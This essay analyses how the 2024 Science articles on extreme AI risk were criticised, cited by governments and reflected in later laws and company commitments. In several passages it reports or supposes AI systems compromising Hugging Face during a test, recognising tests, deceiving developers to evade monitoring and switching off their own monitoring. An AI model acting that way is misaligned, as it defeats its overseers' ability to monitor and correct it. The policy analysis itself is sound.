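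Even if Science published no replies, that would not show that the field agreed with Bengio and colleagues. Critics may have thought a 300-word reply was not worth writing, or the editors may have rejected their letters. Hardwicke and colleagues recommend that journals publish the number of critiques they receive and reject, which would make a lack of replies easier to interpret. Without that number, a lack of replies shows only that readers of the article on the journal's website will not find objections beside it.

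A supporter posted long extracts from the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, and suspected that it was one of the best short introductions to AI risk. The supporter added that the famous names on the article should not affect anyone's view of whether its claims were true, but would affect how policymakers received them.

The critics published their replies elsewhere. Osogami's objections to the April 2024 proposal appeared as a separate paper, as did a University of Virginia researcher's concerns about the biological data controls. Petter Holme used his blog to answer the 2026 essay on collective intelligence. These replies could be much longer than a letter and didn't need an editor's permission, but the original articles don't link to them.

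The most detailed criticism of the July 2025 Policy Forum came from Casper and colleagues before Science published the article, and the group writing it dropped its strictest demand in response. That is a larger change than most letters produce. The timing probably helped, since the group could still revise the article without printing a correction.

### Replies to Nature's editorial

Nature's 2023 editorial drew letters from readers, but the most detailed criticism, a four-page reply by Huw Price and Matthew Connelly, appeared elsewhere. They discussed how improbable a disaster has to be before anyone can ignore it, and accused the editors of failing to consider what would happen if they were wrong.

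This argument draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that sensible institutions choose which mistakes to make more often. A hospital emergency room tests many healthy people with mild chest pain so that it rarely sends home somebody who is having a heart attack. A criminal court does the opposite, acquitting some guilty people so that it rarely convicts an innocent one. Price and Connelly think a warning of human extinction should be treated the way an emergency room treats chest pain, because wrongly dismissing it could lead to billions of deaths, while wrongly taking it seriously wastes time and attention.

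NASA had managers whose job was to weigh engineers' warnings, but no institution had that job for advanced AI in 2023. Price and Connelly concluded that the responsibility therefore fell temporarily on any institution that could influence the debate, including Nature. This is the weakest part of their reply. NASA's managers could stop a launch, whereas Nature's editors could only publish an opinion, which governments were free to ignore. If every influential publication had to treat its opinions as safety decisions, editors could hardly ever write that a danger was exaggerated, even when it was.

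Their complaint about expertise is stronger. In *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, Nature's editors say that "many AI researchers and ethicists" the journal had spoken to were frustrated by the doomsday talk. This is evidence of how some researchers felt about the debate, but it is not an assessment of whether advanced AI could escape control.

The editors did, however, write that a race to build AI-powered military technology was already under way and increased the risk of catastrophic conflict. They were therefore willing to discuss an uncertain future disaster when its cause was familiar. Price and Connelly could have cited this passage to argue that the editors applied a double standard, since nobody had measured the probability of an AI-driven war either.

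### "AI as Normal Technology"

The fullest rebuttal of the case for extreme risk appeared outside both journals, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. Narayanan also co-wrote the Policy Forum that Science published that July. The essay disputes most steps of the May 2024 article's argument, though it is not a direct reply. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge.

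The most important critics of *AI as Normal Technology* are the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The writer Scott Alexander and others in the group replied to the essay in July 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

**Speed.** Bengio and colleagues forecast from the inputs to AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the even slower work of reorganising institutions to use them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign them around it. In medicine, a widely used program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed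 antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, though it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

Alexander and colleagues replied that people were adopting AI unusually fast, and that many professionals, including doctors, already used chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. Both sides can be right, since a doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without her hospital reorganising.

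Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual economic change, but it gives less protection against the dangers in the May 2024 article, because a system can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face during a test.

Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses would notice a system that pursued the wrong goal long before they trusted it with anything important, because a program that misread simple instructions in dangerous ways would fail at small jobs and never get large ones. They regard deliberate deception, in which a system behaves well until it has power, as speculative and as a problem for engineers to study.

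This argument works for ordinary faults, such as a program that follows instructions too literally. It works against deception only if good behaviour in small jobs predicts good behaviour in large ones, which Cohen and colleagues deny in their April 2024 article. Later evidence that models recognise tests has made that assumption harder to defend, although it has not shown that any model is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

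The May 2024 article assumes that a sufficiently capable system might escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this confuses capability with power, and that people decide how much power to give a system. People can limit its access to what a job requires, monitor it, install automatic cut-offs and have its work audited. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people also become more capable by using AI. They therefore doubt that AI will do much better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are valuable because they can be tested.

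Competition might still lead companies to give AI more power than is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with the example of self-driving cars, where Uber and Cruise left the business after serious accidents while Waymo, which had a better safety record, continued. But those accidents were visible and clearly tied to a company. Market pressure works much less well when nobody can trace the harm to a company, or when a single accident is already a catastrophe.

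Alexander and colleagues objected that such external controls would not contain a system far more capable than its supervisors unless its goals were also safe. Neither side has such a system to study. Restricted access and monitoring are useful for existing models whichever side is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse outside the model. A model asked to write a marketing email usually has no way to distinguish a business from a fraudster, because the words may be identical. An email provider can distinguish them when it sees thousands of copies going out. Narayanan and Kapoor extend this argument to other kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, but it is weaker there because email filters improve by catching fraud that has already happened, and defences against pandemics can't be improved that way. Safeguards inside the model also cost relatively little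 for a company that runs it on its own computers, so there is little reason to use only one kind of defence.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe have too little evidence behind them to justify drastic government measures. They particularly object to restricting advanced AI to a few trusted developers. They argue that a society that depends on a few systems would be badly exposed if one failed or was stolen, and that competitors and researchers would have less chance to find the systems' faults.

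This is a better objection than calling the danger unlikely. In the inequality p × r × L > C, given earlier for the May 2024 article, r is the share of the risk that a measure removes. Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect claiming that r could be negative for some restrictions. Those restrictions would make the loss more likely, so no loss would be large enough to justify them. The claim is plausible for a licence that only two or three companies could obtain. It is much less plausible for a power to halt a particular training run, which could be used against the largest developer without restricting its smaller competitors.

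Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning measures that help society withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. They support more research into how people actually use AI and, like Bengio and colleagues, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The two groups disagree mainly over licensing and the power to halt development. Alexander and colleagues objected to the idea that governments could set aside a danger merely because it was speculative.

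In November 2025 members of both groups published a joint article in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", roughly a system that could do whatever people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it were built and deployed in the near future. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a company secretly automating its own research.

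Given the first of these agreements, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends mostly on such a system being far off, or on institutions having time to adapt as it approaches. The last agreement implies that a government would need inspectors, disclosure rules or informants inside the companies, because it can't detect secret research by waiting for products to spread through the economy. The May 2024 article develops this point further than Narayanan and Kapoor's essay does.

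## Citation in government reports and parliamentary debate

A citation in an official document is the easiest evidence to find that an opinion article has reached a government. Officials and politicians cite articles for different reasons. A report may list one as background, to show that researchers have discussed a danger. A bill analysis may use one to support a specific measure, such as compulsory incident reporting. A speaker may mention its authors' prizes to give a warning more weight, without relying on anything they wrote.

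### The International AI Safety Report

The clearest official citation of the May 2024 article is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the report's advisory panel, and the British government holds the copyright.

In their report, Bengio and colleagues list the Science article as reference 700. They number sources in order of first use, and 700 falls in the section on loss of control. The references just before it are early essays by Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener on machines that might outgrow human control. Those just after it are two surveys of expert opinion, studies of whether AI could cause extinction, and several papers that examine or reject the idea. Bengio and colleagues therefore probably cite the article as background, to support a general statement about how seriously researchers take loss of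 control.

The report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not cite the Science article as a reason to license developers. It is also more cautious than the article about judging when rules should tighten. The report describes it as difficult to assess when a model would be likely enough to undermine control "to warrant mandatory mitigation". The article's plan depends on a judgement of this kind, because its rules tighten at capability milestones that somebody has to choose.

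The report cites two other opinion articles in much the same way. The August 2024 Policy Forum on biosecurity is reference 538, among the sources on biological risk and close to the more sceptical *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. Nature's 2021 Comment on cooperative AI is reference 646, between two textbooks on multi-agent systems.

The works that the loss-of-control section cites for the first time include a 2025 paper that Michael Cohen wrote with Bengio, but not the April 2024 proposal to ban some long-term planning agents. The report cites the 2025 paper for research into systems that predict without pursuing goals and could help oversee riskier systems. Cohen's exemption for systems that only imitate people depends on a similar distinction. The report treats that distinction as a subject for research, whereas Cohen wanted it to determine what developers may build.

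Six of the article's 25 authors had a role in the report, including Bengio as chair and Sören Mindermann as his scientific adviser. Researchers routinely cite their own work, and the government-nominated panel could object to anything in the drafts. Still, the report's citation is weaker evidence that officials found the article useful than a citation by civil servants with no connection to it would be.

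The report also includes, without credit, an idea that appears in the article. In his foreword, India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists "if-then" safety commitments among the practical approaches the report highlights. This overlap would not appear in a citation count. The idea may not have come from Science, however, because at least one company had published a policy of this kind before the preprint came out.

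### The British Parliament

The House of Lords Library, which briefs peers before debates, wrote a paper for a debate on 8 January 2026 about keeping advanced AI "safe and controllable". The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had recently warned that autonomous AI systems might one day evade human control. Both 2024 articles in Science on advanced AI were about this risk, but neither appears in the paper's 44 notes. Ten notes refer to the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report or its update. Arguments that Bengio and his co-authors had made in Science therefore reached the peers mostly through the Safety Report, which governments had commissioned.

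For the dispute over whether superintelligent AI threatens human existence, the Library cited two press articles, one in Time calling for a ban and one in the Economist calling the fears overdone. For policy proposals it turned to organisations:

- the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that wants compulsory tests before release and powers for regulators to intervene;
- ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a ban on superintelligent AI;
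- RAND, which the government had paid to study loss-of-control emergencies, and which recommended safeguards for whistleblowers;
- the Center for AI Safety, which wants countries to agree on an international off switch.

Several of these proposals overlap with those in Science. The Library may have preferred organisations because they have staff who keep a position up to date and answer questions about it, whereas an article's 25 authors have no office or spokesperson after publication week.

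The report reached the House of Commons by a similar route. Kyle (2025), then Britain's science secretary, enclosed the first edition in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee. The letter opens with the government's plan to use AI to accelerate growth before turning to the report. Sending the report does not show that it changed Kyle's priorities. Onwurah later promised that her committee would hold Kyle's successor to a commitment to legislate, though nothing suggests that the report was her reason.

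Appeals to a scientist's standing are easier to find in speeches. Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* reproduces a House of Lords debate on a committee report published in February 2024, before either Science article came out. The committee had found a "non-zero likelihood" of existential risk, though not within three years, and one peer did not find this reassuring. The peer described a conversation with Geoffrey Hinton in the House of Lords and said Hinton was widely recognised as one of the "godfathers" of AI and had just won a Nobel prize. Hinton had signed the Science article that spring, but in this passage the peer relies on his reputation and their conversation, and does not mention any article.

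Ministers sometimes appeal to experts without naming any. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". He might have been thinking partly of the May 2024 article, or only of the government's own advisers.

| Document or speech | What it draws on | Use |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | May 2024 article | Background on loss of control |
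| International AI Safety Report 2026 | August 2024 Policy Forum | Background on biological risk |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Nature's 2021 Comment | Background on systems with many agents |
| Lords debate on language models | A conversation with Hinton | Appeal to standing |
| Minister's written answer, December 2025 | "Many experts" | Appeal to standing |

None of these uses supports a specific measure, partly because the international report has to avoid recommendations and a parliamentary library has to stay neutral. Support for a measure is more likely to appear in bill analyses and evidence to committees. The examples are all British or international, so they don't show how the US Congress or the European Parliament has used the articles.

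Brauner (2024), who co-wrote the Science article, restated its proposals for British politicians in *How do we manage the risks from advanced AI systems*, published in the magazine Science in Parliament. He turned them into a list of instructions for governments and companies and simplified the technical ones. For example, the Science article proposes on-site, white-box and fine-tuning access for auditors, but Brauner asks only for "the access needed to evaluate these systems". He also described the authors as "an international consensus of global experts". His article is not an official document, but a researcher who wants politicians to cite a measure probably does better to write for them than to wait for them to read Science.

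### How specific the articles are

Ruhl and colleagues write that science can reach policymakers through "pull", where officials look for the science they need, or "push", where scientists say what should happen, who should do it and how. Their three criteria for Policy Forums (a specific position, a named actor and a named action) measure how closely an article follows the push route.

For example, they gave a high rating to an article on blood donation because it proposed economic rewards for donors and specific steps for the World Health Organization. They gave a medium rating to an article on gridlock in NASA's science planning, which named the people involved but asked them only for a "dialog", and to one on methane leaks, which proposed repairs to the gas system without saying who should make them. They gave a low rating to an article that demonstrated a way to map new companies, because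 it claimed "important implications" for policymakers but proposed nothing.

Both 2024 articles in Science on advanced AI rate high overall, but their proposals are not equally specific:

| Proposal | Who should act | What they should do | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: ban dangerous long-term planners | Governments | Forbid developers from building them above a capability that regulators infer from training resources | High |
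| May: fund safety research | Large technology companies and public funders | Spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use | High |
| May: outside audits | Regulators | Require developers to give auditors access from the start of development | High |
| May: international cooperation | National AI institutions | "Facilitate international agreements and partnerships" | Medium |
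| May: AI that reflects many populations' values | Nobody named | Develop methods for it | Medium |

A stricter reader could lower some of the high ratings. "Governments" and "regulators" are much vaguer than "the World Health Organization", and a British official who agreed completely would still have to work out which department should act. There was a reason to be vague, since the recommendations were meant for several countries, each with its own institutions.

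Bengio and colleagues also cite a smaller share of policy sources than the rating would suggest. By Ruhl and colleagues' definition, roughly 20 to 25 of the 95 references in the authors' own copy are policy sources, or between a fifth and a quarter. The average was over a third for high-rated articles and just under a quarter for medium ones. The comparison is loose because the printed format allows far fewer references, but the low share is consistent with an article that uses much of its evidence to establish that the danger is real.

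The more specific a Policy Forum was, the fewer scholarly citations it received on average, with medium-rated ones averaging 200. The pattern held when Ruhl and colleagues removed a few extremely popular articles, but the evidence is not strong. If specificity made no difference, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time (p = 0.046). The study also can't show that specificity reduces citations, because an article's subject may explain both its rating and its citations. For example, a new method for mapping companies is useful to other researchers in a way that advice to the World Health Organization is not.

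Law journals cited the 220 articles less than once each on average, and only four articles received more than five such citations. This is a poor sign for proposals about liability, licensing and the burden of proof, which need lawyers to turn them into workable rules. But the articles all date from 2011 to 2015, and legal scholars have paid much more attention to AI since then. Two legal scholars co-wrote the April 2024 article with three other people.

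Ruhl and colleagues suggest that universities should also give credit for mentions in agency reports and congressional testimony. These mentions are a better measure of policy work than scholarly citations, but they don't show whether the work influenced policy. Ruhl and colleagues add that policy impact is "notoriously difficult to predict".

### Why a citation does not show influence

Some authors advise governments directly, so their influence may not show up in citations. In 2023, the year the preprint appeared, David Krueger was a research director at Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute. If he persuaded a colleague there that companies should report dangerous incidents, there might be no document that mentions the article he was helping to write.

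A researcher's CV is weak evidence of this sort of influence. Brauner's biography in Science in Parliament lists work presented at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, and citations in "federal bills", but does not give the subject of the work. He has also worked on public health, and the list goes on to include Africa's disease-control agency, so some of this work may have been unrelated to extreme AI risk.

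Campaigners also approach lawmakers directly, on a larger scale. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that she briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians for ControlAI between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third sat in the Commons, a similar share in the Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. This is the group's own account, but it has some outside corroboration. In Westminster Brief's transcript of a January 2026 Lords debate on superintelligent AI, the opening speaker thanks ControlAI for its support. A search for citations of journal articles would find none of this work.

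A search for citations of only the Science version can also miss any influence the preprint had. Governments signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety on 21 May 2024, the day after Science published the article. Diplomats usually settle most of such a text before leaders meet, so the published version can hardly have shaped it. The preprint could have, because officials had had seven months to read it.

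Officials may also cite an article in support of something they had already decided. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 named deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control" as dangers of advanced AI, six months before the Science article, which cites the declaration, warned of both. A government that now cites the article for these dangers is partly citing a view it already held. Ruhl and colleagues mention the wider worry that policy institutions may "cherry-pick" science that supports their decisions.

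Similar wording does not prove influence either, because two documents can share a source. The Science article and the House of Lords Library's briefing both cite a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety. A peer who repeated an argument from that overview might seem to be drawing on the Science article without having read it.

A citation is only weak evidence that an article influenced a policy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the article influenced the policy, and that officials would cite it 40% of the time if it had influenced them and 20% of the time if it had not, as useful support. A citation then raises the chance of influence to about 18%, and the lack of one lowers it to about 8%.

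Distinctive details are better evidence of influence than common proposals. Dozens of people had proposed incident reporting, so a government that adopts it could have got the idea from any of them. If a government decided to spend exactly a third of its AI research budget on safety, the article would be the most likely source. Mistakes can also help identify a source. An official who wrote that the authors wanted companies to spend a third of their *whole* budgets on safety would almost certainly have been working from AAAS's faulty press release. The best evidence would be drafts of a policy from before and after officials read the article, or an official's own account of what changed.

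## The recommendations compared with later law and company practice

Governments have mostly adopted the recommendations that would require AI companies to disclose information, but almost none of those that would stop a company from building or releasing a model. By early December 2026, three American states had passed laws on frontier AI, the European Union could enforce its own, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. No government licensed developers or banned long-term planning agents.

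California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow its template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The template covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can comply with the Act.

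| Proposal | Closest adopted measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A third of AI R&D budgets for safety and ethical use | None | A target, or a duty to publish the share |
| Incident reporting | SB 53 (15 days), Illinois and New York (72 hours), EU code (2 to 15 days) | California's definition leaves out most near misses |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 53's ban on retaliation | Protection for staff outside risk management |
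| Outside auditors with deep access | Audits in Illinois from 2028, and the accord's auditors | A right to inspect or retrain the model |
| Safety cases | The EU code's model reports | A limit on risk set by government |
| If-then commitments | SB 53's penalty for breaking a published framework | Minimum content, and a bar on weakening it |
| Licensing and powers to halt | The EU's power to restrict or recall a model on its market | Any licence, or any power over training |
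| Ban on some long-term planning agents | None | Congress has bills, but no law |

### The one-third target

None of these laws sets a spending target. SB 53 lists what a developer must publish about each new model, including the languages it supports, but the list doesn't include spending on safety, so outsiders can't tell whether a company spends 3% or 33% (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI laws). The act's only plan for public research money is a state computing cluster called CalCompute, and that part takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

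The closest match to the target was a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, three months before the preprint, to give a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The team was to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It broke up in May 2024, and Fortune reported that it never got the promised share. Nobody could enforce the promise, and a regulator would have had no figures to check it against.

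### Incident reporting

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois has the same 24-hour rule but sets the other deadline at 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

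The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- someone steals or alters a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

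"Catastrophic" means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the world and nobody got hurt, the developer would probably not have to tell California. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 injured nobody and probably did far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would count only if the agents deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth category describes. The EU code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers must report within five days.

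The reports California collects are exempt from the state's public records law, and from January 2027 the office will publish only an anonymised annual summary. So few companies are covered that the summary will have to be vague to keep readers from guessing which ones it describes.

The Science article was at most one of many possible sources for this rule. American aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976, and SB 53's findings credit the working group behind the California report of June 2025. California Legislature (2025), an analysis of the bill, names three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Bengio and Hadfield reviewed the California report in draft, so the article may have had some indirect influence.

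### Whistleblower protection

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and report to directors every quarter.

A covered employee is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on making training runs cheaper might notice that a model has been switching off its own monitoring, but the new protection probably wouldn't apply to her because looking for such problems isn't her job. She could fall back on California's older and more general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law. But a company can run a dangerous model without breaking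 any law, which is when she would most need the new protection. The act also doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist.

The protection is fairly strong for the employees it covers. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. SB 53 puts the burden of proof on the developer only here, whereas Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to bear it for the safety of the model itself. California's act also lets employees sue for retaliation, while the Illinois and New York acts expressly rule out private enforcement, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that compared the three state laws. Illinois instead amended its general Whistleblower Act, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

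### Outside auditors

In May 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for auditors who could work on site from the start of development, inspect a model's internals and retrain it. SB 53 requires much less. A large developer must describe its approach to "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risk and summarise how far they were involved with each new model. A company that involved them very little would have to disclose that but would not be breaking the law.

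Illinois was the first state to require an audit. Starting in January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors must have proven expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, and that developers must publish a summary and a redacted report.

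However, this audit checks whether a company follows its own plan, which may be a poor one. If the company's framework promises a test of hacking ability before each release, the auditor can confirm that the test took place. The act, as these law firms describe it, does not clearly entitle the auditor to run a harder test or to check whether retraining removes the model's refusals.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 comes closer to the Science article's recommendations in one respect and is weaker in others. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clause on auditors, who are to judge whether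 the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Such an audit covers the safeguards around a model, which is closer to what the Science article recommended than a check on paperwork.

But the companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the text sets up no common or government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "police yourselves". The accord's structure seems to draw more on accounting than on anything in *Science*. Listed American companies have had internal accounting controls, an outside auditor and an independent audit committee since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 or earlier.

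The accord now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. If they meet the first deadline, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. It may be harder to find qualified people who don't already work for the companies. California took a step towards this in autumn 2026 with laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares this process with the accord's third layer.

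The promises closest to the article's proposal came from AI companies. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Embedded evaluators can in principle see a model while it is in training, which an annual audit doesn't allow. Neither company is legally required to embed evaluators, and either could stop if the arrangement became inconvenient.

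### Safety cases

No American law requires a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks stay within acceptable limits. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, but the state neither approves the assessments nor limits how much risk is acceptable, and developers define their own thresholds. A company could publish an honest assessment that its model was dangerous and still lawfully release it, as long as its own framework did not rule this out.

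Legislators in California and New York tried to go further. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the first version of its RAISE Act, but the amended act does not contain it. This ban is the nearest American equivalent of the acceptable limit that a safety case has to meet, so its failure in both states is better evidence of the article's political prospects than the adoption of incident reports.

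The EU code comes closest to the recommendations. Before a company that follows the code puts a model with systemic risk on the market, it has to give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, what its safety margins are, and under what conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. The report amounts to most of a safety case, but the company still decides what is acceptable, whereas Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to set the limit.

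OpenAI also issued a statement on safety cases in September 2026. The article describes a system in which companies write safety cases and an official can reject them. A company can do only the first part on its own. Companies could also have taken the idea from somewhere other than Science, because Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since 1992.

### If-then commitments

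Companies were making if-then commitments before "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" called for them in Science. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, a month before the paper's preprint. On 21 May 2024, the day after Science published the article, 16 companies at the Seoul summit promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The article came too late to shape that text, though the preprint might have influenced it.

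SB 53 then roughly followed the article's recommendation to build standards on the companies' best promises. According to its findings, the major developers had "already voluntarily established" published safety frameworks. The act requires every large developer to write, publish and follow one. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which only the attorney general can seek. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, one such penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $20 billion risks a fine of up to $600 million.

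The act's main weakness is probably that it enforces whatever the company wrote, rather than the size of the fine. A vague framework is therefore safer for the company than a precise one. For example, a violation is easier to detect if a developer promises never to release a model without specified safeguards once it passes a certain hacking test than if the developer promises to "take the results into account".

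Companies can also withdraw their commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it rewrote its scaling policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. The 2024 article predicted this competitive pressure. SB 53 would not have prevented the change, but it requires a developer that materially alters its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This disclosure is still useful because it lets employees, journalists and legislators see which promise was dropped.

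The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, which could limit this kind of retreat. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. A regulator could impose the same standard on all the signatories without the antitrust risk.

### Licensing and the power to halt

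No American official can refuse a company permission to train a frontier model. Illinois requires developers to register, but registration only identifies them to the state. The federal government reviews some models before release under an executive order of 2 June 2026, but participation is voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained on 9 September that the administration had not published the framework for these reviews, so outsiders could not tell what the government was looking for or how it would respond to a problem.

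Only the EU has anything like the power to order a halt. The European Commission can require a provider to reduce a model's systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, if it has serious concerns about that risk. The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. These powers cover only models on the European market, so the Commission could not stop a training run in Texas or a company's internal use of an unreleased model. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, after the preprint but five months before the Science article.

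The closest match to the article's emergency powers is an American bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the EU's power, this covers training and internal use. But the bill's "imminent" test is stricter than the article's proposal, which would let governments act on "worrying capabilities" that a model could have for months before anybody misused them. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make companies keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

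The FRONTIER Act could also have undone some of the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one clause would have barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed turning this clause into a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, and that the new version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors.

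Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes most bills need there, and the president could veto a bill that passed. The White House has already opposed milder rules. In February it called a Republican's bill in Utah "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which would have required only safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, failed in the state senate. A federal law on reporting and audits therefore looks possible in 2027, but a power to halt development is much less likely.

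### A ban on some agents

No government has adopted the April 2024 proposal to ban sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. SB 53 addresses the danger behind the proposal but does not ban such agents. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", so a large developer must explain how it assesses that possibility, including in models it uses only internally.

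SB 53 also closes one loophole that worried Cohen and colleagues, in which a developer retrains a large imitator as a planner using little additional computing power. The act counts the computing power for the original training together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so it would still cover the retrained model. But the developer doesn't have to report which kind of training it used, and Cohen and colleagues need that information to tell a planner from an imitator.

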